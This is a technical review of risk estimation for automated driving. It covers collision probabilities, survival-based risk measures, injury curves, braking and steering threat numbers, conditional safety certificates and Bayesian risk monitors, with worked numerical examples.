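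*Collision Probability Estimation for Optimization-based Vehicular Motion Planning* (Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues, 2025) introduced the probability part of the method and tested its accuracy against sampling, which the 2026 paper does not do. It took a Monte Carlo estimate with a million samples as the truth. When two cars passed in opposite directions, the estimates with two and three circles differed by up to about ten percentage points, while a fourth circle made little difference. Monte Carlo with 10,000 samples took about 23 times as long as the three-circle estimate. The paper measured error in percentage points, which is a poor guide to accuracy at very small probabilities, because an error of 0.1 percentage points hardly matters when the true probability is 10% but is ten times the true value when it is 0.01%.

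Random variation in Monte Carlo estimates also disturbs planners. In the 2025 paper, a simulated car overtook a slower one eight times under identical conditions, using 1,000 samples per estimate. It took a different path each time, and in four runs the planner reached a point where it could find no permitted trajectory. With three circles, the planner produced smooth, repeatable manoeuvres. However, it accepted a collision probability of up to 20% at each step, which is far too high for a real road, so the experiment supports the three-circle method's stability but not its accuracy for rare collisions. Gradient-based planners need a risk function without jumps, so *Probability-Based Collision Risk Evaluation of Trajectories for Optimal Control Problems* (2026) makes smoothness a design requirement.

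### From single moments to a whole manoeuvre

The integral gives the probability that the vehicles overlap at one moment. A planner needs the probability of a collision at any time during the manoeuvre, which also depends on how overlap at one moment is related to overlap at others. The table shows the effect of this relationship when every step has a collision probability of 0.001.

| Assumption | 20 steps | 200 steps |
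|---|---|---|
| Steps are independent: 1 − (1 − 0.001)ⁿ | 0.0198 | 0.181 |
| Sum of the steps, an upper bound | 0.02 | 0.2 |
| Steps are fully dependent | 0.001 | 0.001 |

Assuming independence between steps suits hazards that arise anew at each step, such as rocks falling at random onto a mine road. For a robot standing next to a pillar whose position is uncertain, full dependence is the better assumption, because the robot collides with the pillar either at every step or at none, so waiting longer adds no risk.

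Most traffic lies between these cases. If the robot drives past the pillar, each step covers some new ground where the pillar might be. Paiola and colleagues show that the collision probability is then the probability that the pillar lies anywhere in the area the robot sweeps. When the steps cover separate areas, this equals the sum of the probabilities for each step, because the pillar can be in only one of them. When they cover nearly the same area, it is close to the probability for a single step.

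The 200-step column shows a flaw in assuming independence. If the planner divides the same manoeuvre into 200 steps instead of 20, the calculated risk rises from 2% to 18%, even though the car's movement and the overlap probability at each moment are unchanged. With ever finer steps, it approaches 100%. The sum also rises as the steps get finer. *Collision Probabilities for Continuous-Time Systems Without Sampling* (2020) explains that the sum overstates the risk because it ignores the correlation between neighbouring moments. Coarse steps can understate the risk, since a fast vehicle may cross the car's path between two of them.

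Satellite operators face the same difficulty over hours instead of seconds. *Computing the Instantaneous Collision Probability between Satellites using Characteristic Function Inversion* (2024) points out that two satellites cannot collide more than once, so a collision two hours from now rules out another at four or six hours. Anyone calculating the probability of a collision at a given time therefore has to assume that none has happened before.

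One remedy is to calculate the collision probability per unit of time, which *A New Approach To Estimate The Collision Probability For Automotive Applications* (2017) argues is the basic quantity. The paper derives this rate from the probability that the other vehicle crosses the boundary of the car's outline. A vehicle already inside the outline does not enter it again at the next time step, so the sum of the rate over time converges as the steps become finer.

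Weiss and Behl (2025), in *Probabilistic Collision Risk Estimation through Gauss-Legendre Cubature and Non-Homogeneous Poisson Processes*, use a simpler rate for racing cars. They calculate the overlap probability P(t) at selected moments, convert it to a rate λ(t) = P(t) / (1 − P(t)), and obtain the risk of the whole manoeuvre as

1 − exp(−∫ λ(t) dt).

Their method had on average 77% less error than five existing methods on 446 overtaking manoeuvres from a Formula One simulation, and it ran 1,000 times a second. However, the formula implicitly treats P(t), which has no unit, as a rate per second. Treating it as a rate per tenth of a second would give about ten times the risk for small probabilities. If the 20 steps in the table last 0.1 s each, the formula gives 0.002, a tenth of the value for independent steps. This choice of rate worked well for overtaking at racing speed, but engineers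 would have to check it again for a car moving slowly past pedestrians.

### Survival probability and the chance of escape

Researchers at the Honda Research Institute go further and include the chance that something prevents the predicted collision. In Eggert and Puphal (2023), *Continuous Risk Measures for Driving Support*, two kinds of event compete. A critical event, such as a collision, happens at a rate c(s) that rises as the predicted distance between the vehicles shrinks. An escape event makes the prediction invalid, for example because a driver brakes, and happens at a constant rate e. The probability that neither has happened after s seconds is the survival probability

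S(s) = exp(−∫₀ˢ [e + c(u)] du)

and the total risk is

R = ∫₀^∞ c(s) S(s) ds.

Suppose two cars will collide in 4 s if both keep their speed, and the escape rate is 0.5 per second. The probability that nothing prevents the collision is exp(−2), so the risk is about 14%. One second before the predicted collision, the risk is about 61%. A constant-speed prediction thus gives a moderate risk for a distant conflict and a high risk for an imminent one. An early danger also reduces the weight of later ones, because the car may crash before it reaches them.

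Eggert and Puphal tested the measure on 14 real crashes from GIDAS, a German database of investigated accidents. They altered the vehicles' paths or speeds to create a near-crash and a harmless version of each, giving 42 scenarios. They compared the measure with the peak overlap of two normal distributions and with time to closest encounter, which extends time to collision to cover vehicles that narrowly miss each other. Each measure triggered an alarm when its value exceeded 0.7.

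| Measure | Average warning, car following | Average warning, junction | False alarms, 14 near-crashes | False alarms, 14 harmless cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time to closest encounter | 0.47 s | 0.45 s | 11 | 2 |
| Overlap of distributions | 1.36 s | 0.85 s | 13 | 2 |
| Survival-based risk | 1.46 s | 1.14 s | 3 | 0 |

Survival-based risk warned earlier and raised fewer false alarms, so changing the threshold of another measure could improve one of its results only by worsening the other. However, the sample is small, and a third of the scenarios ended in a crash, a far higher share than in real traffic. The test shows that the measure can separate crashes from near-crashes, but not that a value of 0.7 means a 70% chance of a crash.

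The constant escape rate is also a strong assumption, because it gives a car on a dry road with a free lane beside it the same chance of escape as a car on ice between two lorries. If engineers set the rate too high, the model underestimates the risk from every distant danger.

Puphal, Probst and Eggert (2023), in *Probabilistic Uncertainty-Aware Risk Spot Detector for Naturalistic Driving*, derive the collision rate from the overlap of the two vehicles' position distributions. They found that with circular distributions, two cars passing safely on a straight road appear as dangerous as two cars that narrowly miss each other at right angles. Stretching the distributions along the lanes fixes this. They also make the uncertainty grow with speed, because otherwise a car waiting at a junction appears likely to roll into cross traffic. Their formula treats vehicles as points, so its values need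 scaling before they can serve as probabilities. *Risk-Based Filtering of Valuable Driving Situations in the Waymo Open Motion Dataset* (2025) uses a similar model to pick out interesting scenes from recorded traffic, which requires only a correct ranking.

### How badly people would be hurt

A collision at walking pace and one at motorway speed can have the same probability, so the system also has to estimate severity. The usual measure is the car's impact speed for a pedestrian, and the vehicle's change of velocity during the crash for the people inside it. If two vehicles with masses m₁ and m₂ collide at closing speed v and stay together, the velocity of the first changes by v · m₂ / (m₁ + m₂). In such a collision between a 1,000 kg car and a 2,000 kg van at a closing speed of 60 km/h, the car's velocity changes by 40 km/h and the van's by 20 km/h.

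Many risk estimators use kinetic energy instead. The energy that goes into deforming the two vehicles is

E = ½ · m₁m₂ / (m₁ + m₂) · v².

*Intersection Warning System for Occlusion Risks using Relational Local Dynamic Maps* (2023) models damage as the energy transferred between the colliding parties. *Optimization of Velocity Ramps with Survival Analysis for Intersection Merge-Ins* (2023) multiplies the collision rate in the survival formula by a damage term.

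Tolksdorf and colleagues (2026) use a formula like the one above, but replace v² with v₁² + v₂² for head-on collisions and with v₁² − v₂² when the first vehicle runs into the back of the second. This understates how much more severe head-on collisions are. In their examples, one car travels at 15 m/s and the other, of equal mass, at 5 m/s. The closing speed is 20 m/s head-on and 10 m/s from behind, so the head-on crash releases four times as much energy, but their formulas make it only 1.25 times as severe.

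Each type of contact also has a hand-set weight: 20 for the front of one car hitting the middle of the other, 5 for front against front, and 1 for all other contacts. When a car drove into the side of a stationary one at 50 km/h, the peak risk was 121,000 for an impact at the driver's door, 107,000 near the front and 69,000 near the rear. These figures rank the impacts in a plausible order but do not correspond to numbers of injuries, so an engineer cannot compare them with a limit on deaths or serious injuries.

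Injury curves provide that link. Researchers collect crashes in which they know both the speed and the injuries, and fit a function that gives the probability of a certain injury at each speed. Rosén and Sander (2009), in *Pedestrian fatality risk as a function of car impact speed*, fitted one to German crashes in which the front of a car hit an adult:

P(death) = 1 / (1 + exp(6.9 − 0.090 v))

with v in km/h. The curve gives a 1.5% risk of death at 30 km/h, 3.6% at 40 km/h, 8.3% at 50 km/h and 18% at 60 km/h.

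The curve does not cover children, lorries or non-fatal injuries. It averages over adults of all ages, although older people are more fragile. The estimated risk also depends heavily on which crashes are sampled. Rosén and Sander found much lower risks than most earlier studies, mainly because those studies had included too many severe crashes. An estimator with an accurate collision probability can therefore still get expected injury badly wrong if its injury curve comes from an unrepresentative sample.

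The system also has to apply the curve to each possible impact speed and then average the results. Suppose the impact speed is equally likely to be 20 or 60 km/h. The risk of death at the average speed of 40 km/h is 3.6%, but the average of the risks at the two speeds is 9.4%, because the curve gets steeper between them.

### Why the less likely collision can carry more risk

Plan A has a collision probability of 0.01, and a collision would cause a serious injury with probability 0.02. Plan B has a collision probability of only 0.002, but a collision would cause a serious injury with probability 0.3.

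| Plan | Collision probability | Injury probability in a collision | Probability of injury |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.0002 |
| B | 0.002 | 0.3 | 0.0006 |

Plan A might be to squeeze slowly past a parked van, and plan B to pass it with more room but at high speed. Plan B is five times less likely than plan A to end in a collision but three times more likely to injure someone. A planner will therefore choose B if it minimises collision probability and A if it minimises injury.

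The ranking of plans can also depend on which injuries are counted. Slow collisions rarely kill but can still break bones, so a plan with few expected deaths may have many expected nonfatal injuries. Combining the two into one figure requires a weight for each kind of injury, and those weights cannot be derived from a collision model.

### What an expected value hides

An expected value does not show how harm is distributed. Suppose plan C has a 10% chance of causing 1 unit of harm, and plan D has a 0.1% chance of causing 100 units. Both have an expected harm of 0.1 units. The total expected harm to several people also does not show who bears the risk. Moving closer to a cyclist to get away from a lorry may leave the total unchanged while shifting the danger from the car's passengers to the cyclist.

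Tail measures give more weight to the worst outcomes. The best known is conditional value at risk (CVaR), which comes from finance. It is the average harm in the worst fraction α of outcomes, and for a harm H it equals

CVaR = min over c of { c + E[max(H − c, 0)] / α }.

Plans C and D have the same expected value, but CVaR for the worst 1% of outcomes is 1 for plan C and 10 for plan D.

In ordinary driving, whether CVaR adds anything to expected harm depends on α. Crashes are so rare that even the worst 1% of outcomes are mostly drives without a crash. The best c is then zero, and CVaR equals the expected harm divided by α. If a serious injury counts as 1, plan A has a CVaR of 0.02 and plan B of 0.06, so they rank in the same order as before. A planner that limits CVaR for the worst 1% or 5% of outcomes will rank such plans in the same order as one that uses expected harm.

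CVaR can change the ranking of the plans only if α is smaller than the probability of harm in at least one of them. The result then depends on the rarest futures in the prediction, which are the hardest to estimate. With α = 0.1% and 1,000 sampled futures, CVaR depends on a single sample.

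## Estimating what the system can still do to avoid or soften a crash

A predicted collision may still be avoidable. Whether a car can stop for a pedestrian who steps out from behind a van depends on its brakes, the road surface and how quickly its computer reacts. The system therefore also has to estimate its own capability. It can then work out controllability from that capability and the scene.

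### Grip, brakes and steering

Tyre grip limits both braking and steering. A car's horizontal acceleration in any direction is at most about μg, where μ is the coefficient of friction between tyre and road and g is 9.8 m/s². Braking at 8 m/s² requires a μ of about 0.8, which dry asphalt usually provides. On a wet road with worn tyres, μ may be only 0.4, which limits braking to about 4 m/s².

The car's acceleration shows how much grip it is using, which is only a lower bound on how much is available. If the car brakes at 2 m/s² and the wheels hold, μ is at least 0.2, which is true of almost any surface except ice. The limit becomes apparent only when a wheel starts to lock and the antilock system intervenes. Wheel slip, the small difference between the speed of the tyre's surface and the speed of the car, gives an earlier hint, because a tyre tends to slip slightly more on a slippery road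 for the same braking force. In gentle driving this extra slip is small, and tyre pressure, temperature and wear also affect slip. Cameras, rain sensors and reports from cars ahead provide indirect evidence.

A monitor checks the brakes and steering by comparing commands with responses. If a given brake pressure slows the car less than it should, the pads may be worn or overheated. A heavy load or a downhill slope has the same effect, so the monitor must also estimate mass and gradient. For steering, it compares the commanded wheel angle with the measured one. Ordinary driving uses only a fraction of the available braking force, so a fault that appears only at full pressure can stay hidden until an emergency. A cautious system therefore plans with the braking it can almost certainly achieve rather than its best estimate, as the safe-distance formula of Responsibility-Sensitive Safety does.

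### Sensor range, delay and uncertain perception

The sensor range that matters for safety is the distance at which the system reliably detects a pedestrian, which may be much shorter than the greatest distance at which the sensor detects anything. Fog, darkness and dirt reduce this range. Software can track it by recording how far away objects are when the sensors first detect them, or how many mapped landmarks the sensors find, but neither check reveals a pedestrian whom the sensors never detect.

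The delay runs from when the pedestrian becomes visible until the brakes take hold. It includes the time to capture an image, detect her, plan a response and build up brake pressure. The system can use timestamps to measure how long most of these steps take as it drives, which matters because an overloaded processor takes longer. At 50 km/h, the car travels another 1.4 m for every additional 0.1 s of delay.

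Machine-learned detectors also make mistakes that no component check will reveal. Schneider and colleagues describe an "uncertainty wrapper", which estimates how likely a model's output is to be wrong under current conditions, such as fog. Its estimates are often so high that the system would react too frequently. Combining estimates from several moments is one remedy. Another approach compares the current input with the training data and treats unfamiliar input as uncertain.

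Combining data from several moments helps only if the errors are at least partly independent. A detector that misses a pedestrian in 10% of images would miss her in three successive images only 0.1% of the time if the misses were fully independent. But if it misses her because of her dark coat, it may miss her in all three. At ten images a second, the car also travels another 2.8 m while the system waits for two more images.

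### Conditional safety certificates

The capabilities of a whole machine depend on those of its parts, and sometimes on other machines. Schneider and colleagues combine these capabilities using conditional safety certificates, or ConSerts, which their institute has been developing for over ten years. A ConSert lists the safety guarantees that a component can give and the conditions under which each holds. The conditions are either demands on other components or runtime evidence, meaning facts that the system checks while it runs.

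Engineers write the ConSert during development, and safety experts or an authorised body check the argument behind it by hand before issuing it, as they would for an ordinary certificate. The only thing left to determine at runtime is which conditions hold.

Schneider and colleagues illustrate this with a tractor and a round baler, a towed machine that rolls cut hay or straw into bales. The baler can control the tractor's speed and steering, and may use a third-party scanner to locate the row of cut crop. Its manufacturer knows the interfaces from industry guidelines, but does not know how safe the functions behind them are in the particular tractor that a farmer connects. Two machines that are safe on their own may be unsafe together, so someone has to take responsibility for the combination:

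1. The manufacturers agree that the maker of the baling application is responsible for the whole combination.
2. Its engineers analyse the hazards of baling, such as the tractor accelerating or steering when it should not.
3. They deal with causes inside the baler by conventional safety engineering, and turn causes in the tractor or scanner into demands on those machines.
4. In operation, the components at the bottom of the hierarchy determine their own guarantees and pass them upwards.
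5. The baling application works out what it can guarantee for the whole combination and sets limits such as a top speed.

In an invented example, the baler may steer the tractor and drive it at up to 15 km/h if the tractor guarantees both no unintended acceleration and no unintended steering, and the scanner guarantees its position to within 10 cm. If only the acceleration guarantee holds, the baler may control the speed up to 8 km/h while the farmer steers. If that guarantee fails too, the farmer must control both speed and steering. When dust blocks the scanner, its guarantee lapses and the baler falls back to 8 km/h. Without the ConSert, the baler's manufacturer would always have to assume the worst tractor and the worst scanner.

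A car could use the same scheme internally. Its braking system might guarantee 8 m/s² if both hydraulic circuits work and the road is dry, and 4 m/s² otherwise.

The simple logic makes ConSerts easy to check but coarse. If a guarantee requires at least 6 m/s² of braking, 5.9 m/s² fails the requirement, while 6.1 and 9 m/s² satisfy it equally. The scheme also covers only combinations of conditions that engineers foresaw, and false runtime evidence leads to a false guarantee. Schneider and colleagues suggest extending the logic to probabilities. They also regard the lack of common data formats between manufacturers as a significant obstacle to sharing such information.

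### How hard the car has to brake

Capability becomes controllability only in relation to a particular scene, because weak brakes matter little on an empty road. Required deceleration makes the connection for braking. For a stationary obstacle, or a pedestrian crossing at right angles, it is

a_req = v² / (2(d − vτ))

where v is the car's speed, d the distance to the obstacle and τ the delay before the brakes take hold. Dividing a_req by the hardest braking currently available gives the brake threat number. Below 1 the car can stop in time, and above 1 it cannot.

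Suppose the pedestrian steps out from behind the van when the car is 25 m away and travelling at 50 km/h (13.9 m/s). With a delay of 0.5 s, the car covers 6.9 m before it starts to brake. It has 18.1 m left, so it needs a deceleration of 5.3 m/s² to stop in time. The table shows how the required deceleration changes with the road, the speed and the delay.

| Speed | Available braking | Delay | Stopping distance | Brake threat number | Result |
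|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 km/h | 8 m/s² (dry) | 0.5 s | 19 m | 0.67 | Stops 6 m short |
| 50 km/h | 4 m/s² (wet) | 0.5 s | 31 m | 1.34 | Hits her at 25 km/h |
| 40 km/h | 4 m/s² (wet) | 0.5 s | 21 m | 0.79 | Stops 4 m short |
| 50 km/h | 8 m/s² (dry) | 1.0 s | 26 m | 1.09 | Hits her at 14 km/h |

Driving 10 km/h slower makes up for the wet road in this scene. A delay of 1 s makes the collision unavoidable even on a dry road, so an estimator that tracks the brakes but assumes a fixed delay can be badly wrong.

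Time to collision does not reflect any of this, since at 50 km/h it is 1.8 s whether the road is wet or dry. *Acceleration Based Collision Criticality Metric for Holistic Online Safety Assessment* also points out that rating a scenario by its smallest time to collision is contradictory, because the formula assumes a constant relative speed, but such a minimum can occur only if the relative speed changes.

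A stopping calculation can also check controllability ratings from other sources. *SAFARI* (2026), a benchmark for language models that help with hazard analysis, includes a car slowing from 40 km/h with a vulnerable road user crossing 33 m ahead. Human experts rated controllability C1, simply controllable, while a language model rated it C3, the worst class, which raised the integrity level from B to D. A driver who takes 1.5 s to react would have to brake at 3.8 m/s² to stop in time, which is easy on a dry road and supports the experts' rating. If the road surface limited braking to 4 m/s², almost no margin would remain, and C1 would be hard to defend.

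### Steering and the time left to react

A car that cannot stop in time may still be able to steer around the obstacle. To move sideways by a distance y in the remaining time t, it needs a lateral acceleration of roughly 2y/t². Dividing this by the available lateral acceleration gives the steer threat number. The formula underestimates how hard the manoeuvre is because it leaves out the time the tyres take to build up sideways force and the need to straighten out afterwards.

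In the van scene, 1.3 s remain after the delay. Moving the car 2 m to the side in that time takes a lateral acceleration of 2.4 m/s², which gives a steer threat number of 0.30 in the dry and 0.59 in the wet. Steering would avoid the collision on the wet road, where braking cannot. If the pedestrian keeps walking in the same direction and the car has to move 3.5 m, the wet-road figure rises to 1.04 and steering cannot avoid the collision either. Braking and steering share the same grip. A car that brakes at 5.3 m/s² on the dry road has at most 6.0 m/s² left for steering, and one that uses all its grip for braking cannot steer.

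Time to react expresses the same limits as a deadline. Wagner, Groh and colleagues, in *Using Time-to-React based on Naturalistic Traffic Object Behavior*, calculate it from three times:

- Time to brake is how long the car can wait before it must brake fully.
- Time to steer is how long it can wait before it must steer as hard as possible to one side.
- Time to kickdown is how long it can wait before it must accelerate fully to get clear.

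The time to react is the longest of the three, because the car needs only one manoeuvre that avoids the collision. With the pedestrian 25 m ahead, the time to brake is 0.93 s on a dry road and 0.06 s on a wet one. The time to steer 2 m aside is 1.09 s on a dry road and 0.80 s on a wet one. Since the car needs 0.5 s to respond, it can still avoid the collision on the wet road, but only by steering. If an oncoming car occupies the other lane, the time to react on the wet road drops to 0.06 s and the collision is unavoidable.

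*Criticality Metrics* (Westhofen, 2026), a catalogue of more than forty such measures, lists thresholds from the literature for time to brake. A situation counts as critical below 1 s, and 0.4 s has been used as the point for selecting a minimal-risk manoeuvre. By the first threshold, the van scene is critical even on the dry road, where the car stops with 6 m to spare. The catalogue also rates time to brake as less specific for automated vehicles than for human drivers. People mostly react by braking, whereas an automated car may find another way to avoid the crash after the time to brake has expired.

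How the other road user will move is uncertain, so Wagner and colleagues calculate the time to react for many possible movements. In their example, a car travels alongside another that may merge into its lane. Of 100 sampled movements, 86 led to a collision within the 3 s prediction period, the earliest after 1.0 s. Steering away was the best response, and the shortest time to react was 0.8 s.

Wagner and colleagues then weight each possible collision by the time it leaves to react. A collision that leaves less time than the car needs to respond counts fully, and one that leaves more than a chosen maximum counts as zero. Between these points, the weight falls at a rate the user sets. For example, if the car needs 0.5 s, the maximum is 3 s and a collision leaves 1 s, the weight is 80% with a linear decrease. It is 36% or 8% with the steeper curves they plot for steepness values of 2 and 5.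 They therefore call the result a threat level, not a collision probability. They designed it for analysing test drives afterwards, when computing time matters less.

### The manoeuvres that remain open

Threat numbers and time to react describe only the car's single best escape, so they do not distinguish a car with one escape from a car with many. *A Metric to Quantify the Hazard Avoidance Capability of Vehicles* (Hegde, 2019) measures the share of the car's reachable space that remains after removing the trajectories that end in a collision. This share falls if a lorry pulls up in the next lane, even when the car can still brake in time.

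Having several manoeuvres available protects the car against a mistake about any one of them. If the brakes are weaker than expected, the car can still steer. However, a share of reachable space is not a probability. A car with 10% of its reachable space left that can stop reliably in its own lane may be safer than a car with 40% left, all of it on loose gravel. Weighting each manoeuvre by the chance that the car could carry it out would give a better estimate of controllability.

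The same calculation can identify which road users are limiting the car's options. The system removes one road user from the scene, recalculates the open manoeuvres and compares the results. If removing the oncoming car adds many safe paths while removing a parked one changes nothing, the oncoming car is the greater threat.

Computing time limits what such a measure can do. Hegde's measure takes 380 ms to predict 2.5 s ahead, and a car at 50 km/h travels 5.3 m in those 380 ms. The brake threat number takes only a few arithmetic operations, so a system could compute it in every cycle and use Hegde's measure to plan ahead, before anyone steps into the road.

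### From a threat number to a chance of harm

To turn a brake threat number into a probability of a crash, the system must account for its uncertainty about its own capability. A threat number of 0.67 does not by itself mean a 67% or a 33% chance of a crash. Suppose the estimator gives an 80% chance that the road allows braking at 8 m/s² and a 20% chance that it allows only 4 m/s². The average is 7.2 m/s², which gives a threat number of 0.74. Because this is below 1, the car appears able to stop, even though there is a 20% chance that it cannot.

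Tejada and Legius, in *Towards a Quantitative “Safety” Metric for Autonomous Vehicles*, include this chance of avoidance in a single risk formula:

R = P(H) · (1 − P(A)) · P(I | H)

where P(H) is the probability of the hazard in the next few seconds, P(A) is the probability that the vehicle can avoid it, and P(I | H) is the probability of severe injury or death if it occurs. The three factors correspond to exposure, controllability and severity in ISO 26262. Tejada and Legius worked out a method for P(H) and left P(A) to later work. Hegde's thesis, which Tejada supervised, is one attempt to supply it.

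They treat the hazard and its avoidance as independent, and acknowledge that this is a first approximation. Rain can affect both. Suppose that roads are wet half the time, that the hazard has a 0.5% chance of occurring on dry roads and a 1.5% chance on wet ones, and that the car avoids it 95% of the time on dry roads and 50% of the time on wet ones. Multiplying the averages gives a 0.28% chance of an unavoided hazard, but the correct figure is 0.39%. A system that calculates both probabilities for the current conditions avoids this error to the extent that it knows those conditions.

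The estimate of P(H) should also assume that the car keeps to its original plan. If the motion prediction behind P(H) already assumes that the car brakes for the pedestrian, multiplying by 1 − P(A) counts that braking twice.

The formula also considers only whether the car can avoid a crash, although an unavoidable crash may still be made much less severe. On the wet road, braking reduces the impact speed from 50 to 25 km/h. According to the risk curve that Rosén and Sander fitted for adult pedestrians, this lowers the risk of death from 8.3% to about 1%. An estimator that ignores braking because the car cannot stop in time overstates the risk of death almost ninefold in this example.

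The remaining severity also affects which manoeuvre is best. If the car swerves on the wet road without braking and the pedestrian walks on into its path, it hits her at nearly full speed. If it brakes, it will certainly hit her, but at 25 km/h. Swerving gives her a lower risk of death only if it works more than about 89% of the time. A controllability measure that counts only avoided collisions would rank swerving higher even if it worked just half the time.

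### Controllability and severity in Feth's work

Feth's dissertation rates collision risks with general controllability and severity metrics, which SINADRA later extended, according to Schneider and colleagues. Because these metrics do not include the weather, the same approach towards the pedestrian would receive the same rating on a wet road as on a dry one, although the outcome is very different.

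An earlier experiment used a still simpler measure and did not separate controllability from severity. Feth, Akram and colleagues (2018), in *Dynamic Risk Assessment for Vehicles of Higher Automation Levels by Deep Learning*, trained a neural network to estimate risk directly from camera images and distance information. They took about 106,000 scenes from the video game Grand Theft Auto V and labelled each with the inverse of the time headway. Time headway is the distance to the nearest vehicle ahead divided by the car's own speed. They capped the inverse at 20 per second and scaled it from 0 to 1, so a score of 0.21 means the car would reach the other vehicle's present position in 0.24 s.

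The inverse headway does not account for braking, grip or injury. It also treats the vehicle ahead as stationary, so it overestimates the risk of normal following. Feth and colleagues chose it as a proof of concept because more selective measures give zero for most scenes and would have required far more training images.

The network's mean squared error on the test images was 0.0147, which corresponds to a typical error of 0.12 on the scale from 0 to 1. Feth and colleagues treat a headway of 1.5 s as a threshold between critical and uncritical scenes, which corresponds to a score of only 0.033. The average error is therefore a poor guide to whether the network puts a scene on the correct side of the threshold. In one example, the true score was 0.75 and the network gave 0.39, but both scores are far above the threshold, so even this large error would not have changed the classification.

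### Splitting controllability into transferability and predictability

Threat numbers apply to a car whose driving function still works. If that function fails, avoiding harm depends on a fallback taking over (transferability) and on other people anticipating what the car will do (predictability). A June 2026 proposal by Shinde and colleagues combines the two in one score.

Transferability ranges from T0 (a fully redundant system that continues without interruption) to T3 (no dependable fallback). Engineers must base the class on the lower confidence bound of the fallback's success rate for a stated type of fault and operating condition. After 29 trials without a failure, the 95% lower confidence bound is only about 90%. Raising it to 99% takes 299 such trials. If the evidence supports a class one step worse than the designed class, engineers must qualify the claim, test further or restrict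 where the vehicle operates. If it is two steps worse, the claim is invalid for those conditions.

Predictability runs from P0 to P3 and depends on four measurements:

- Conformity compares the car's motion with the range of motion that people would expect in that situation.
- Intent clarity measures how certain an observer can be about what the car will do next.
- Signal consistency checks whether indicators and brake lights match the movement.
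- Kinematic surprise counts abrupt movements that have no visible explanation.

The worst of the four determines the class. The score for intent clarity is 1 minus the observer's uncertainty, measured as entropy divided by its maximum. If a pedestrian thinks the car is equally likely to stop or drive on, the score is 0. If she is 90% sure that it will stop, the score is 0.53, not 0.9.

The combined class is

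C_u = min(3, T + Δ)

where T is the number of the transferability class, and Δ is 0 for P0 and P1, 1 for P2 and 2 for P3.

| Predictability | T0 | T1 | T2 | T3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P0 or P1 | C0 | C1 | C2 | C3 |
| P2 | C1 | C2 | C3 | C3 |
| P3 | C2 | C3 | C3 | C3 |

If a blocked hard shoulder lowers a fairly predictable car (P1) from T1 to T2, its combined class worsens from C1 to C2.

These classes are ordinal, so they rank cases but don't measure how far apart they are. Adding them treats the step from T0 to T1 as equal to the steps from T1 to T2 and from P1 to P2, though nobody has measured any of these steps. Shinde and colleagues call the formula an illustrative convention and list alternatives, such as taking the worse of the two classes. A car rated T0 and P3 would then receive C3 instead of C2, while a car rated T2 and P2 would receive C2 instead of C3. Neither rule is always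 stricter, and choosing between them would require data on how hazardous events end.

The score also cannot represent partial success. A fallback that reduces the crash speed from 50 to 25 km/h and one that leaves it unchanged may both be rated C3. A planner also cannot multiply C2 by a collision probability to get expected harm. It needs the measured success rate behind the class, which Shinde and colleagues require engineers to record. The success rate is therefore more useful at runtime than the class, which is mainly a summary for the safety case.

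The score's weight in the formal rating is also unclear. Shinde and colleagues state that it supplements the standard controllability class and does not justify a lower integrity level, but they also enter it in the standard's table, where a low score corresponds to a lower integrity level. In *Functional Safety Assessment in Autonomous Vehicles*, Shastry replaces controllability with a Risk Mitigation Factor, which rates the vehicle's ability to make decisions during a hazardous event.

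### Whether other people's reactions may count

ISO 26262 allows engineers to count other people's reactions, such as a pedestrian stepping back or a driver braking. Ignoring these reactions would overstate the risk, but *STEAM & MoSAFE* notes that other road users often have only a limited ability to control the event. How much a reaction lowers the estimated risk therefore has to depend on whether that particular person could see the danger, understand it and respond in time.

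Shinde and colleagues' condition for understanding is that the car's intention must become clear early enough for the other person to respond before having to commit to an action. The response time differs between pedestrians, cyclists, car drivers and lorry drivers, so engineers have to establish it separately for each. In the van scene, the condition is not met however clearly the car behaves, because the van hiding the pedestrian also blocks her view of the car.

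A driver approaching an automated car that has stopped in its lane may meet the condition. At 108 km/h (30 m/s) and with a reaction time of 1.5 s, a driver who sees the stopped car from 150 m away on a straight road has to brake at 4.3 m/s², which is feasible on a dry surface. If a bend hides the car until the driver is 80 m away, the driver has to brake at 12.9 m/s², which is beyond the grip of ordinary tyres. The estimate should therefore include no credit for the driver's reaction after the bend, and only partial credit on the straight road, because some drivers will be looking elsewhere.

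Counting the same reaction twice is a particular danger here. Some motion predictors already include the chance that other drivers yield to the car's plan. If the controllability estimate then adds the chance that they brake, the same reaction lowers the estimated risk twice. Shinde and colleagues prohibit a related form of double-counting at design time. If engineers use a fallback, or a behaviour that makes the car more predictable, to justify a better controllability class, they may not normally count it again as a measure that meets the resulting safety requirement.

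A runtime estimator can calculate the risk both with and without the other person's evasive action. If the plan is acceptable only with that action, it depends on someone who may not have noticed the car.

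## Models that combine situation, faults and safeguards into one risk figure

Some estimators calculate risk from its causes, including the weather, the road layout, faults in the system and the condition of its safeguards. For example, a pedestrian waiting at a crossing makes it more likely that the car in front will brake, and a blurred camera makes it more likely that the automated car will respond too late. A trajectory predictor often raises the estimated risk only after somebody starts to move differently, although the cause may be visible earlier.

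### Bayesian networks and SINADRA

A Bayesian network is a diagram of linked quantities, usually causes and effects, with probabilities attached. One node might stand for "somebody is waiting at the crossing" and another for "the car ahead brakes hard", with an arrow from the first to the second. Each node has a table that gives its probability for every combination of its direct causes. When the system observes some of the nodes, it can use Bayes' rule to update the probabilities of the others.

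Reich and Trapp (2020) proposed building runtime risk monitors from such networks in *SINADRA* (Situation-Aware Dynamic Risk Assessment). They wanted the monitor to imitate how people reason about risk from uncertain knowledge, and they outlined a process for assuring the network during development. According to Schneider and colleagues, the monitor's inputs include road structure, lighting, weather, traffic rules and interactions between road users. Its output is a risk classification for particular behaviours the car might carry out. SINADRA complements ConSerts, which cover the system's capabilities.

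In 2021, Reich and Wellstein introduced an open-source software component that works in four steps:

1. It detects the class of situation, for example following another car towards a crossing.
2. A Bayesian network estimates what the other road user intends to do.
3. The component generates a distribution of trajectories from those intentions.
4. It assesses the risk that these trajectories create for the automated car.

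They tested it in the driving simulator CARLA by estimating the risk that a vehicle in front would brake. In an invented example, an automated car follows another car towards a crossing, and its sensors give a 70% probability that somebody is waiting there. The network's table gives a 40% chance of hard braking if somebody is waiting and 2% if nobody is. The chance that the front car brakes hard is then 0.7 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.02, or 28.6%.

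Now the front driver lifts off the accelerator. Suppose drivers do this before 80% of hard stops, but only 10% of the time otherwise. By Bayes' rule, the probability of hard braking rises to 76%. If the automated car would fail to stop in 5% of such cases, its collision risk rises from 1.4% to 3.8%. A prediction that assumes constant speed would still put the risk close to zero.

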